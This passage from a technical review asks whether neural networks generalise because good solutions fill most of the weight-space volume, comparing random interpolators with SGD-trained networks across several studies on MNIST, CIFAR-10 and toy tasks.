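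However, the measurement compares single regions, whereas the volume hypothesis is about the total volume of good and bad regions. There could be far more bad regions than good ones, and on a toy problem Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they checked on SGD's path. Guess and check avoids this difficulty because it draws from all the interpolating settings.

### The original experiment

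In *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images apart, using 2 to 32 examples. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, in a version with more than 10,000 weights. For guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They confirmed that this LeNet could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test examples, so a random draw could have found a very bad solution.

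Random interpolators did much better than linear classifiers and seemed to do about as well as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss and made comparisons within each bin. Networks with lower loss did better on test images, even though all of them classified the training images perfectly. Scaling up the weights of such a network lowers its loss without changing any of its answers, so they divided each layer's weights by their norm before sorting the networks.

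Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the loss bins, since most random interpolators have a high loss. If SGD generalises well because it reaches low loss, then comparing only networks with equal loss hides its advantage. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that networks with the same normalised loss generalise about equally well however they were found.

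For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two other methods that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concede that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves step by step does not sample evenly from the weight settings that fit the training data, so its success shows only that good generalisation doesn't require gradients.

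### Why the range of starting weights matters to SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the original experiment put SGD at a disadvantage. They fitted 2,000 LeNets with each method to the same 16 MNIST images, eight 0s and eight 7s. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the networks trained with SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, SGD's average rose to 96.3% and the average for random draws hardly changed.

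The range from which guess and check draws weights doesn't affect its results because, in a ReLU network without biases, scaling a layer's weights scales the output without changing its sign. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 therefore produces the same classifiers, with the same probabilities, as drawing them between −0.2 and 0.2.

SGD, by contrast, responds to the size of the output as well as its sign. The loss on one example is

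ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the other's. As m grows, the loss falls with a slope of 1/(1 + e^m). LeNet has five layers, so widening the range of every layer from 0.2 to 1 multiplies m by 5⁵ = 3,125. Suppose that a network with small weights classifies an image correctly by a margin of m = 0.01. The slope is then about 0.5, and SGD keeps pushing the margin up. With the wider range, m is 31 and the slope is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. SGD practically stops once the last training image is on the right side, even if the boundary between the classes passes very close to it.

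Peleg and Hein checked this explanation by measuring the gradients, which did collapse early when training started from the wide range. They also used SGD to further train 500 networks that guess and check had already fitted to the 16 images. Nearly all improved, and their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. These networks could therefore represent good solutions, but random draws seldom produced them. Results were similar for other pairs of classes, such as birds and ships, and for training sets of 4 and 32 images.

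The narrower claim about networks with equal loss was not supported either. After one pass through the data, SGD with Kaiming initialisation produced networks with about the same range of normalised losses as random draws, but SGD's networks were still more accurate within each loss bin. With the original weight range, Peleg and Hein found nearly equal average accuracies without using bins, whereas Chiang and colleagues reported that SGD would be far more accurate without them. This discrepancy remains unexplained, though the two groups may have trained SGD differently.

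So on these tasks a typical interpolator is clearly worse than the network SGD finds, but much better than chance. For the digits 0 and 7, SGD's accuracy is 46 percentage points above chance, and that of random draws is 33 points above. The architecture and the prior must account for all 33 points. SGD looks more important when measured by mistakes, since its networks make only about a fifth as many as the randomly drawn ones.

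### How a normalisation can reverse the effect of width

Chiang and colleagues again compared networks within the same loss bin and reported that wider LeNets generalise better under guess and check. Peleg and Hein traced this result to how the loss was normalised.

Normalising is meant to turn a network's output into something like a distance between an image and the boundary where the predicted class flips. The correct divisor would be the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. If that constant is 2, an image with an output of 6 is at least 3 units from the boundary. Dividing every layer by its norm divides the output by the product of those norms. For a ReLU network, this product is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, but it can be much larger, especially if the network is wide.

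For example, a layer that passes k values on unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it doesn't magnify anything. Its weight matrix has k ones and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √k. Normalising by the norm therefore divides the output by 2 if the layer has 4 units and by 10 if it has 100, although the Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases.

A wide network therefore gets a higher normalised loss than a narrow one with the same boundary. It needs an unusually large margin to enter a low-loss bin, which probably explains why the wide networks in that bin do so well. Peleg and Hein instead estimated the Lipschitz constant from the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. When they divided by this estimate, the accuracy of random draws within a bin fell as width increased. The estimate can be too low because the network may be steeper somewhere between the images. They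 therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

### Width helps SGD and depth helps neither method

To compare widths, Peleg and Hein shrank LeNet from 43,746 weights to as few as 269 for MNIST. Even the smallest version could fit any labels on the training sets they used, which had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment with a five-layer fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each training set they collected 100 networks per method, and averaged the results over four training sets of each size.

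SGD's accuracy improved with width in every case, while the accuracy of random draws stayed about level, apart from a small rise among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random draw fits the training images also stayed nearly constant. Margins grew much larger with width under SGD but only slightly larger for random draws. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

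They also trained the narrowest networks on 400 images, and these still fitted every image and generalised well. So a narrow network can represent a good solution that SGD doesn't find with only a few dozen examples. This is the closest the experiment comes to finding a narrow teacher, although the solutions it found are not exact.

To compare depths, Peleg and Hein started with a narrow five-layer LeNet and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer. On MNIST this reduced the network from 4,753 weights to 2,263, then 469, then 198. Random draws did worse in the deeper networks for all three architectures. SGD also did worse with depth on harder pairs of classes, but did about the same on easy ones such as 0 and 7. Since neither method improved with depth, they attribute the effect to the architecture. The number of weights is unlikely to be the cause, because varying only the width changed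 that number much more without affecting how well random draws did.

These trends are nearly the reverse of those in matrix factorisation, where width hurt random draws and depth helped them. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that deep networks drawn at random do well with plenty of data, as other deep networks do, but nobody can check this by their method.

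Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions, but it could also happen because they compute simpler ones. A deep ReLU network with random weights may give every image the same label, and then it cannot fit images from two classes. Berchenko gives an example of a deep network that nearly always outputs zero.

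### A guarantee that weakens while the results stay level

The finding that accuracy stays level as width changes is closely connected to the finding that the probability of fitting stays constant. When one image is added to a training set, the share of weight settings that fit the larger set equals the share that fit the original set, multiplied by the fraction of those that also label the new image correctly. Averaged over possible new images, this fraction is the test accuracy of random interpolators. So if a narrow and a wide network have the same probability of fitting training sets of every size, their random interpolators must have about the same accuracy.

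The guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues behaves differently. Suppose that the smallest LeNet, with its weights rounded to four bits, could label every 0 and 7 correctly. Counting plain copies of it inside wider LeNets gives these numbers for an error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%:

| Weights in the student | Constrained weights | Guaranteed share of copies | Sufficient number of examples |
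|---|---|---|---|
| 269 | 269 | 10^−324 | 7,600 |
| 4,753 | 714 | 10^−860 | 19,900 |
| 43,746 | 2,146 | 10^−2584 | 59,600 |

The sufficient number of examples grows nearly eightfold from the smallest student to the largest, but the same increase in width made no visible difference to random draws in the experiments. The experiments used continuous weights, and Madhow and Wang's guarantee for such weights also requires a number of examples proportional to the student's width.

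This suggests that the guarantee is very loose, and that the looseness comes from counting copies, not from the general argument about random search. Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the error in terms of the number of draws the search took, without assuming a teacher. If the typical number of draws does not depend on width, neither does that bound. However, it is uninformative here because, with 32 images, it would beat a coin flip only if the search succeeded within about 1,900 draws.

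The probability of fitting should level off as networks widen, plausibly because a wide random network's outputs on a fixed set of images approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution, like the entries of a wide matrix product. The correlations between outputs for different images depend on the architecture but hardly on the width. The probability of producing a particular list of labels then approaches a fixed positive value, whereas the share of random networks that exactly copy a teacher shrinks towards zero.

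Width can still matter to random draws. The experiments cover easy tasks with a few dozen images, far fewer than the thousands in the table, and small differences between functions can matter more when there are more examples to fit. In matrix factorisation, width provably does harm, while Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks with binary weights did slightly better under random sampling.

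### Why the method stops at a few dozen images

Guess and check discards a network that classifies 31 of 32 images correctly, and the next draw starts from scratch. If each network guessed between two classes with equal probability for every image, the expected number of draws needed to fit them all would double with each added image, from 65,536 for 16 images to about 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, it would grow tenfold with each added image.

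The relation between fitting and accuracy gives a better estimate than treating networks as coin flips. Each extra image multiplies the expected number of draws by about one divided by the current test accuracy. At an accuracy of 83%, each image adds about 20% to the number of draws, and 100 more images multiply it by about 10⁸. At 60%, the same 100 images multiply it by about 10²². The number of draws still grows exponentially, but the rate depends heavily on the task. This is consistent with the training set sizes Peleg and Hein could handle, which were 128 images for the easy pair 0 and 7 but only 24 for CIFAR-10.

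Using only small training sets also biases the evidence, because random interpolators have little chance to improve with so few examples. Buzaglo and colleagues put the practical limit at a few dozen examples. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 by estimating volumes with a random walk through weight space, in which each step starts where the last one ended.

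## Image classifiers with up to 600 examples: estimating the volume at each test accuracy

Guess and check stops working beyond a few dozen images because the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the number of images. For an ordinary digit classifier whose random interpolators score between 67% and 75% on test images, going from 300 to 600 training images would multiply the number of draws by somewhere between 10³⁷ and 10⁵³. Physicists have a similar problem when they count rare arrangements of atoms, and they solve it with a random walk that favors whatever it has rarely visited. Three studies have applied this method to neural networks, and their results conflict in ways that depend on both network size and the amount of data.

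### A table of weight settings

In physics, the density of states is the number of arrangements of a system at each energy. For a neural network, it can be the number of weight settings (or their volume, if weights are continuous) at each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, written g(A, Q). We can work out g(A, Q) by hand for the two-unit network with 81 weight settings. Suppose the correct function is ReLU(x), the training example is x = 1 with label 1, and the test example is x = −1 with label 0.

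| | Test example wrong | Test example right |
|---|---|---|
| Training example wrong | 26 | 41 |
| Training example right | 4 | 10 |

The volume hypothesis concerns only the bottom row, where 10 of the 14 interpolating settings also get the test example right.

Larger networks have too many possible weight settings to list. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single unit with 100 weights, each −1 or 1. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰ settings at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

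### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau (2001), in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, start from the observation that a random walk would visit every cell of such a table equally often if it avoided each cell in proportion to its size. The walk changes a few weights at random and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(old cell) / g(new cell))

In the small table, it always accepts a move from the cell with 41 settings to the cell with 4, but accepts the reverse move with probability 4/41, or about 10%. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each cell, whereas plain sampling would make 5% of its draws from the smallest cell.

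The difficulty is that this rule uses g, which is the unknown quantity. The algorithm therefore starts with a crude guess and corrects it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 in every cell, and set a modification factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Change a few weights at random, compute the new accuracies, and accept or reject the change using the current estimates.
3. Multiply the estimate for the walker's current cell by f, and add one to that cell's count of visits.
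4. Check from time to time whether the counts are roughly flat. A common criterion is that every cell has at least 80% of the average number of visits. If so, reset the counts to zero and replace f by its square root.
5. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Errors in the estimates correct themselves. If the estimate for a cell is too low, the walker enters that cell too often, and each visit raises the estimate. A large f gives rough estimates quickly, and smaller values refine them. Belardinelli and Pereyra's *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* uses a different schedule, in which the correction eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the elapsed time.

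The walker can approach a rare cell in stages, whereas plain sampling has to hit it directly. Suppose that the volume shrinks tenfold at each of 100 successive levels of accuracy. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁰⁰ draws to hit the last level once. The walker only has to get from each level to the next, and it becomes more likely to move on as its estimates for the levels it has already visited grow. The volume of the last level is then the product of 100 ratios of one tenth each.

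A walker can still get stuck in one part of weight space. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, divide the range into overlapping windows, each with its own walkers and its own estimates of g. Now and then the algorithm proposes that walkers i and j in neighbouring windows swap their current settings, X and Y, and accepts with probability

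min(1, [gᵢ(X) / gᵢ(Y)] × [gⱼ(Y) / gⱼ(X)])

Both settings must lie in the overlap. A setting can then move from window to window across the entire range, which frees walkers that get stuck. Vogel and colleagues used this method to handle a model of lipid molecules whose density of states spanned more than 1,600 orders of magnitude.

The walk gives only the ratios between cells. Turning them into absolute numbers requires covering the entire table and scaling the total to the known number of settings.

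### Small networks in which random interpolators beat gradient descent

Ge Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the algorithm to a toy problem, predicting whether a point is black or red from its coordinates. The training set had 20 points of each colour along two intertwined spiral arms. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units, with weights confined to a fixed range. At each level of training loss, Zhang averaged the test accuracy over all weight settings in proportion to their volume. He compared the result with 100 networks trained to the same loss by Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

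The trained networks averaged between 71% and 78% accuracy on test points. The volume average was higher in all eight comparisons, at between 83% and 87%. Extending the training from 2,000 to 5,000 passes through the data reduced the difference for every network, from 11 or 12 percentage points to between 9 and 11, so gradient descent may still have been improving the networks when training stopped. Among weight settings that fitted all 40 training points, extra layers moved most of the volume towards higher test accuracy and extra width moved it towards lower accuracy, as in matrix factorisation. Zhang called the effect of width counterintuitive and did not explain it.

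Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to real data in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), where entropy means the logarithm of volume. For the larger networks, they treated the weights as the positions of atoms and simulated their motion, with forces that again keep the system away from levels it has already visited. The simulation moves all the weights at once and uses gradients to measure volumes, not to minimise the loss.

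| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD at equal training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a point on a spiral | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 250 | 362 | Better, about 76% against 68% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,500 | 43,604 | Much better |
| Band gaps of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

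The polymer network was built on a chemical language model with fixed weights, so much of its tendency toward good solutions may have come from that model's earlier training. To check the method, Yang and colleagues confirmed that typical networks with a high training loss are no more accurate than guessing, at 50% accuracy for two classes and 10% for ten.

The typical network's lead over trained networks shrinks as width increases. On a spiral task with numerical labels and 250 training examples, Yang and colleagues varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units. The lead was gone at 1,000 units, where the network had more than a million weights. They used Adam for this comparison because SGD did much worse. The lead also shrank with width on house prices, digits and polymers. This could be because width hurts typical interpolators, as Zhang found, or because it helps trained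 networks, as Peleg and Hein found for SGD.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up by the same group, reports an even larger advantage for typical networks in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalises. It attributes this to gradient descent, which can trap a network in a region of weights where it fits the training data but generalises badly, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid in a disordered glass.

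These comparisons favour the typical network in one respect. Guess and check accepts any network that classifies the training examples correctly, however narrowly, whereas Yang and colleagues found the best typical networks at a very low training loss. On the digits, typical accuracy kept rising until the loss was about e⁻⁴. A network with a loss that low classifies its training images by a comfortable margin, so these networks are probably a better selection than those that guess and check accepts.

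### Three training set sizes on the same networks

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with those of Peleg and Hein, in whose experiments random draws did clearly worse than SGD. They suggested that whether random draws do worse depends on the amount of data. Peleg and Hein had used very few images, so Pakman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

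Every weight in their networks was −1 or 1. The base model had one convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs, with 75,958 weights in total. The deeper model had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had 128 hidden units. For gradient descent they used BinaryConnect, which updates a continuous copy of each weight in small steps and rounds it to −1 or 1 when computing the network's output.

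Even with Wang-Landau, the estimates took a lot of computation, because each step requires testing the network on about 10,000 images. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walkers in parallel and looked only at settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a window of ten percentage points around the peak. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walker. Because they did not cover the full table, they could estimate which test accuracy is most common among interpolating settings but not what share of all settings interpolates. We therefore cannot get the p in Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee from these results.

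The next table gives the most common test accuracy among random interpolators, followed by the average for gradient descent on the full training set, both in percent.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
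| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base model on MNIST, gradient descent's lead falls from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

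The deeper model is an exception, since its gap on MNIST falls from 25.7 points to 8.3 but then rises to 12.6. The rise could be noise, because gradient descent varied by 4 to 6 points in these two cases and the table has no error bars for random interpolators. With SGD on small batches, the gap also widens slightly between 300 and 600 examples for the deeper model on both data sets and for the base model on Fashion-MNIST. The noise that small batches add to training doesn't explain the advantage over random draws, because gradient descent on the full training set did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases.

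Doubling the width of the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random interpolators by one to three points in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the sixth. This is the opposite of what Zhang found, although doubling the width only once is a small test.

### Points of accuracy and rates of error

A short calculation shows why random interpolators improve with data. On average, a network with test accuracy q fits N additional examples with probability q^N, which adds N ln q to the logarithm of the volume at that accuracy. Going from 300 to 600 examples therefore multiplies the volume at 80% accuracy, relative to the volume at 70%, by (0.8/0.7)³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Because ln q rises with q, the peak of the curve of log volume against accuracy moves towards higher accuracy. The peak also gets narrower, because the graph of ln q bends downwards. Pakman and colleagues found that the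 curves sharpened with more data in every case. For linear classifiers, Chen and El Alaoui derived a volume curve mathematically, with a height that depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

This filtering makes the shrinking gap less informative than it looks. Gradient descent's lead in accuracy cannot exceed the error rate of random interpolators, because no method scores above 100%. If that error rate falls to zero with enough data, the gap in percentage points must close too, even if gradient descent always makes half as many mistakes. The ratio of the two error rates avoids this problem.

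| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider | 1.71 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.56 |

With 30 MNIST examples, random interpolators make 1.6 to 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent, and with 600 they make about twice as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls for all three networks as the number of examples grows, partly because gradient descent does not improve between 300 and 600 examples in the base model and gets slightly worse in the deeper one. Comparing against small-batch SGD instead of full gradient descent also lowers the base model's ratio on MNIST, from 1.62 to 1.37.

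For all three networks on both data sets, random interpolators with 600 examples scored lower than gradient descent with 300. Switching from random interpolators to gradient descent at 300 examples therefore raised accuracy more than doubling the data did, whether the gains are measured in points or ratios. But with 600 examples, the architecture, the prior and the data already account for most of gradient descent's improvement over guessing. On MNIST, where guessing scores 10%, the base model's random interpolators achieve 38% of that improvement with 30 examples and 83% with 600.

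### Why the amount of data is not the whole explanation

Yang and colleagues used 40 training examples for the spiral task and 250 for the digit task, which doesn't fit Pakman and colleagues' description of these experiments as high-sample. The 250 digits fall within the range that Pakman and colleagues studied themselves. With 250 digits, Yang and colleagues found typical networks 8 points ahead of SGD, whereas with 300, Pakman and colleagues found them 17 points behind gradient descent in the base model.

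One of the digit networks has 362 weights and the other has 75,958. Most of the reversal comes from the gradient method, which scored 68% in the small network and 83% in the large one, while typical interpolators scored about 76% in the small network and 67% in the large one. Gradient descent often has trouble finding good solutions in small networks, so network size probably matters at least as much as the number of examples. The trend with width that Yang and colleagues reported also supports this. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also used different kinds of weights and different definitions of a good fit.

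Pakman and colleagues say that binary networks differ from typical continuous ones and that they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. The difference matters especially for the narrow-teacher argument, because binary networks lack the zero weights that Theorem 4.3 relies on. A wide binary network has to neutralise spare units in a way that constrains more weights, such as pairing two units that cancel each other. The experiment does not show how random interpolators would perform if weights could be zero.

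### Whether volume can be a basic explanation

Pakman and colleagues also object to using the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. They write that in that role it is either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a weight setting generalises depends on data outside the training set.

The charge of tautology is correct for guess and check. A random interpolator lands in each region in proportion to its volume, so saying that random interpolators usually generalise is the same as saying that generalising interpolators have most of the volume. For networks trained by gradient descent, the hypothesis could be false. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* expresses the odds that training ends in region A rather than region B as the ratio of their volumes multiplied by the ratio of the average densities with which training covers them. A strong volume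 hypothesis implies that the density ratio is 1 whenever the two regions have the same training loss. A weaker one requires only that the volumes matter more than the densities. The MNIST results with 30 examples count against the strong version, at least if all networks with zero training error are treated as fitting equally well, because gradient descent reached a test accuracy 30 points above the level where nearly all the interpolating volume lies.

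g(A, Q) is a definite number once someone has specified the correct labels and the distribution of inputs, so "ill-defined" seems too harsh. Pakman and colleagues used weeks of computing time to estimate it. But its value depends on both the network and the task, as the contrast between ReLU(x) and |x| in the two-unit network illustrates.

Their preferred explanation, that good solutions occupy a large volume because of a bias toward simple functions, has good support. Mingard and colleagues prove that in the fully chaotic limit, the extreme of the large-weight regime they tested, the prior over functions becomes uniform, so fitting the training data gives no information about other inputs. Good solutions therefore lose their advantage when the bias toward simplicity disappears.

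But a preference for simple functions is not enough for generalisation either. The correct function must also be simple in the sense that the architecture favours, and parity, for example, is not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues more generally that bounds based on compression connect to generalisation only through an assumption about the learning problem, and that the choice of language for measuring simplicity is part of the learner's bias. It also warns against using the success of machine learning to support the assumption, since the assumption is supposed to explain that success.

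## Networks trained by gradient descent: do they land where the volume is?

Guess and check returns each function in proportion to its volume, but nobody trains practical networks that way. Gradient descent starts from weights drawn from a prior and moves them towards a fit. Earlier comparisons of test accuracy show that the trained network can be more or less accurate than a random interpolator, but not whether training tends to produce the same functions as random draws. Researchers have studied this by counting how often training arrives at each function and by measuring how much volume surrounds the networks it produces.

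### What follows if bad solutions are rare

For the 100-bit program, now with 2,000 training examples, the corollary of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that functions with an error of 10% or more almost certainly fill less than 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the interpolating volume. A training method that returned such a function in one run out of ten would be returning bad settings at least 140 million times as often as their volume warrants. A method that generalises badly here must therefore be strongly biased towards a tiny part of the interpolating volume.

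The theorem doesn't rule out such a bias, because its proof concerns only random draws. A factor of 140 million also isn't large for a training method, because the interpolating settings may make up as little as 10⁻³⁰ of all settings in this example, and any method that finds them quickly must favour them enormously. Training normally favours settings that fit, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour the bad ones among them, but this expectation doesn't follow from the theorem. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical methods are biased towards bad interpolators.

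Gradient descent's bias can also help it generalize. On the linear classifiers discussed above, gradient descent from zero reaches a set of weight settings with zero volume, yet it generalizes better than a typical interpolator.

If the starting point is the only random part of training, the probability that training ends at a given function is the prior volume of the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. This set differs from the set of weight settings that compute the function, so their volumes can differ too.

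### A million training runs on the same images

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two probabilities function by function. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They treated two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training data.

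To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they trained the network a million times from different random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and recorded the labels the network gave to the test images.

Guess and check is impossible with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues drew from a Gaussian process instead. This is the joint Gaussian distribution that a random network's outputs approach as its width goes to infinity. A standard formula gives the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known. They drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution and converted each output into a label by its sign.

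The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. The probabilities of these functions under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian-process draws.

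Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and with several variants of SGD. The match was usually looser with the standard classification loss, possibly because the Gaussian-process calculation needs a further approximation for that loss.

The agreement on 913 functions is weaker evidence than it seems. Each test image had its own error rate, and errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a function is therefore close to a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. SGD and the Gaussian process will give hundreds of functions similar probabilities if the same few images are hard for both, with similar error rates.

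The random draws also differ slightly from guess and check, because the main calculation treats the labels as target values of +1 and −1, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. The randomly drawn networks may therefore fit the labels by a wider margin than a typical interpolator does.

### The objection from infinite width

Pakman and colleagues object that the comparison rests on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, which do not hold for practical networks. The experiment compares finite networks trained by SGD with infinitely wide random ones. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit, and earlier tests had found the approximation accurate for untrained networks. But they cite work by Wenzel and coauthors, who found larger differences between trained and random networks when sampling finite networks directly.

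The guarantees based on copies of a narrow teacher give no assurance at infinite width, yet the infinitely wide random networks made only 1.61% errors. This supports the view that architecture favours good functions, but counting copies of a narrow network cannot explain why. Random draws fail in wide matrix factorisations, and the difference seems to be that a wide ReLU network still gives correlated outputs to similar images.

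A second infinite-width theory, the neural tangent kernel, describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, no better a match than random draws gave, even though it models gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps cause the mismatch.

### First-order agreement and second-order differences

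Mingard and colleagues conclude that volume determines the outcome of training to first order, while the details of training have second-order effects. They distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of how to make them generalise better. The second-order effects look small on the logarithmic scale they use for probabilities, but can make a large difference to the number of mistakes. With Adam and the standard classification loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered it to 2.14%.

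Agreement was much weaker when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Training found almost all the functions with large volume, but also many with very little. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the random draws. Gradient-based training therefore favoured functions with less volume and higher error in this experiment. This does not contradict the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, which requires correct labels.

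Mingard and colleagues explain both results by how widely the functions' volumes vary. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, its basin of attraction is probably larger too, even if the training method distorts the ratio by a factor of a thousand. Random labels reduce the differences in volume, so the same distortions can change which functions training finds most often. This heuristic is plausible, but it sets no limit on how much a training method can distort the ratio.

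### When gradient descent samples like a random draw

Theory also gives a reason to expect agreement. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* summarises a standard argument that SGD with small steps and small batches behaves like a particle jostled by heat and eventually samples from a Gibbs distribution. The argument assumes that the noise from random batches varies slowly across weight space.

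Real training doesn't fit this picture exactly. *Almost Bayesian* reports that the weights of small networks at first spread faster than a particle in ordinary random motion, and later more slowly. It models the later stage as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. Within a region of similar geometry, the weights then settle into a Gibbs distribution whose temperature depends on the geometry. The paper offers this to explain the correlation Mingard and colleagues found. However, the theory describes the end of long training runs, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training as soon as the network fitted its data.

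Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give a simple example of how the result of gradient descent can differ from a random draw. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in a steep direction and 1 in a shallow one. A Gibbs distribution is then about three times narrower in the steep direction. Noise-free gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of e¹⁰ in the steep direction in the time it takes to shrink it by a factor of e in the shallow one. If the starting points were equally spread in both directions, their spread is then about 8,100 times narrower in the steep direction.

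They therefore think training is unlikely to sample weights exactly as a random draw would. They find it more reasonable to make the weaker claim that training ends in a given low-loss region with probability roughly proportional to the region's volume, but does not sample evenly within it.

### The volume around one trained network

To test such ideas on larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose measure the region around a single trained network, which they call the anchor. They follow straight lines out from the anchor in every direction until the network's behaviour has changed by a fixed amount. The points on these lines form a star-shaped neighbourhood, whose local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution fall inside it.

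The change in behaviour is measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the anchor's output probabilities and the altered network's, usually with a cutoff of 0.01. Computing the divergence requires inputs but no labels. A Gaussian starting distribution keeps the volume finite even when some weights have no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank.

Like Huang and colleagues, they estimate the volume from distances in random directions. For a uniform prior and n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance from the anchor to the edge of the neighbourhood. With a million weights, a direction in which the edge is only 1% further away contributes 10⁴³²¹ times as much to this average. A few directions in which the edge is unusually far away can therefore contain nearly all the volume, and a sample of 100 or even 3,000 directions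 will almost certainly miss them.

For example, suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 100. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction mixes short and long axes, and the short ones determine where it meets the edge. The typical distance from the centre to the edge is about 1.4, so the volume estimate is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

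Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by importance sampling. They choose directions that favour flat axes, along which behaviour changes slowly, and then divide each result by a factor that corrects for choosing those directions more often. They find the flat axes with little extra computation by using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores during training.

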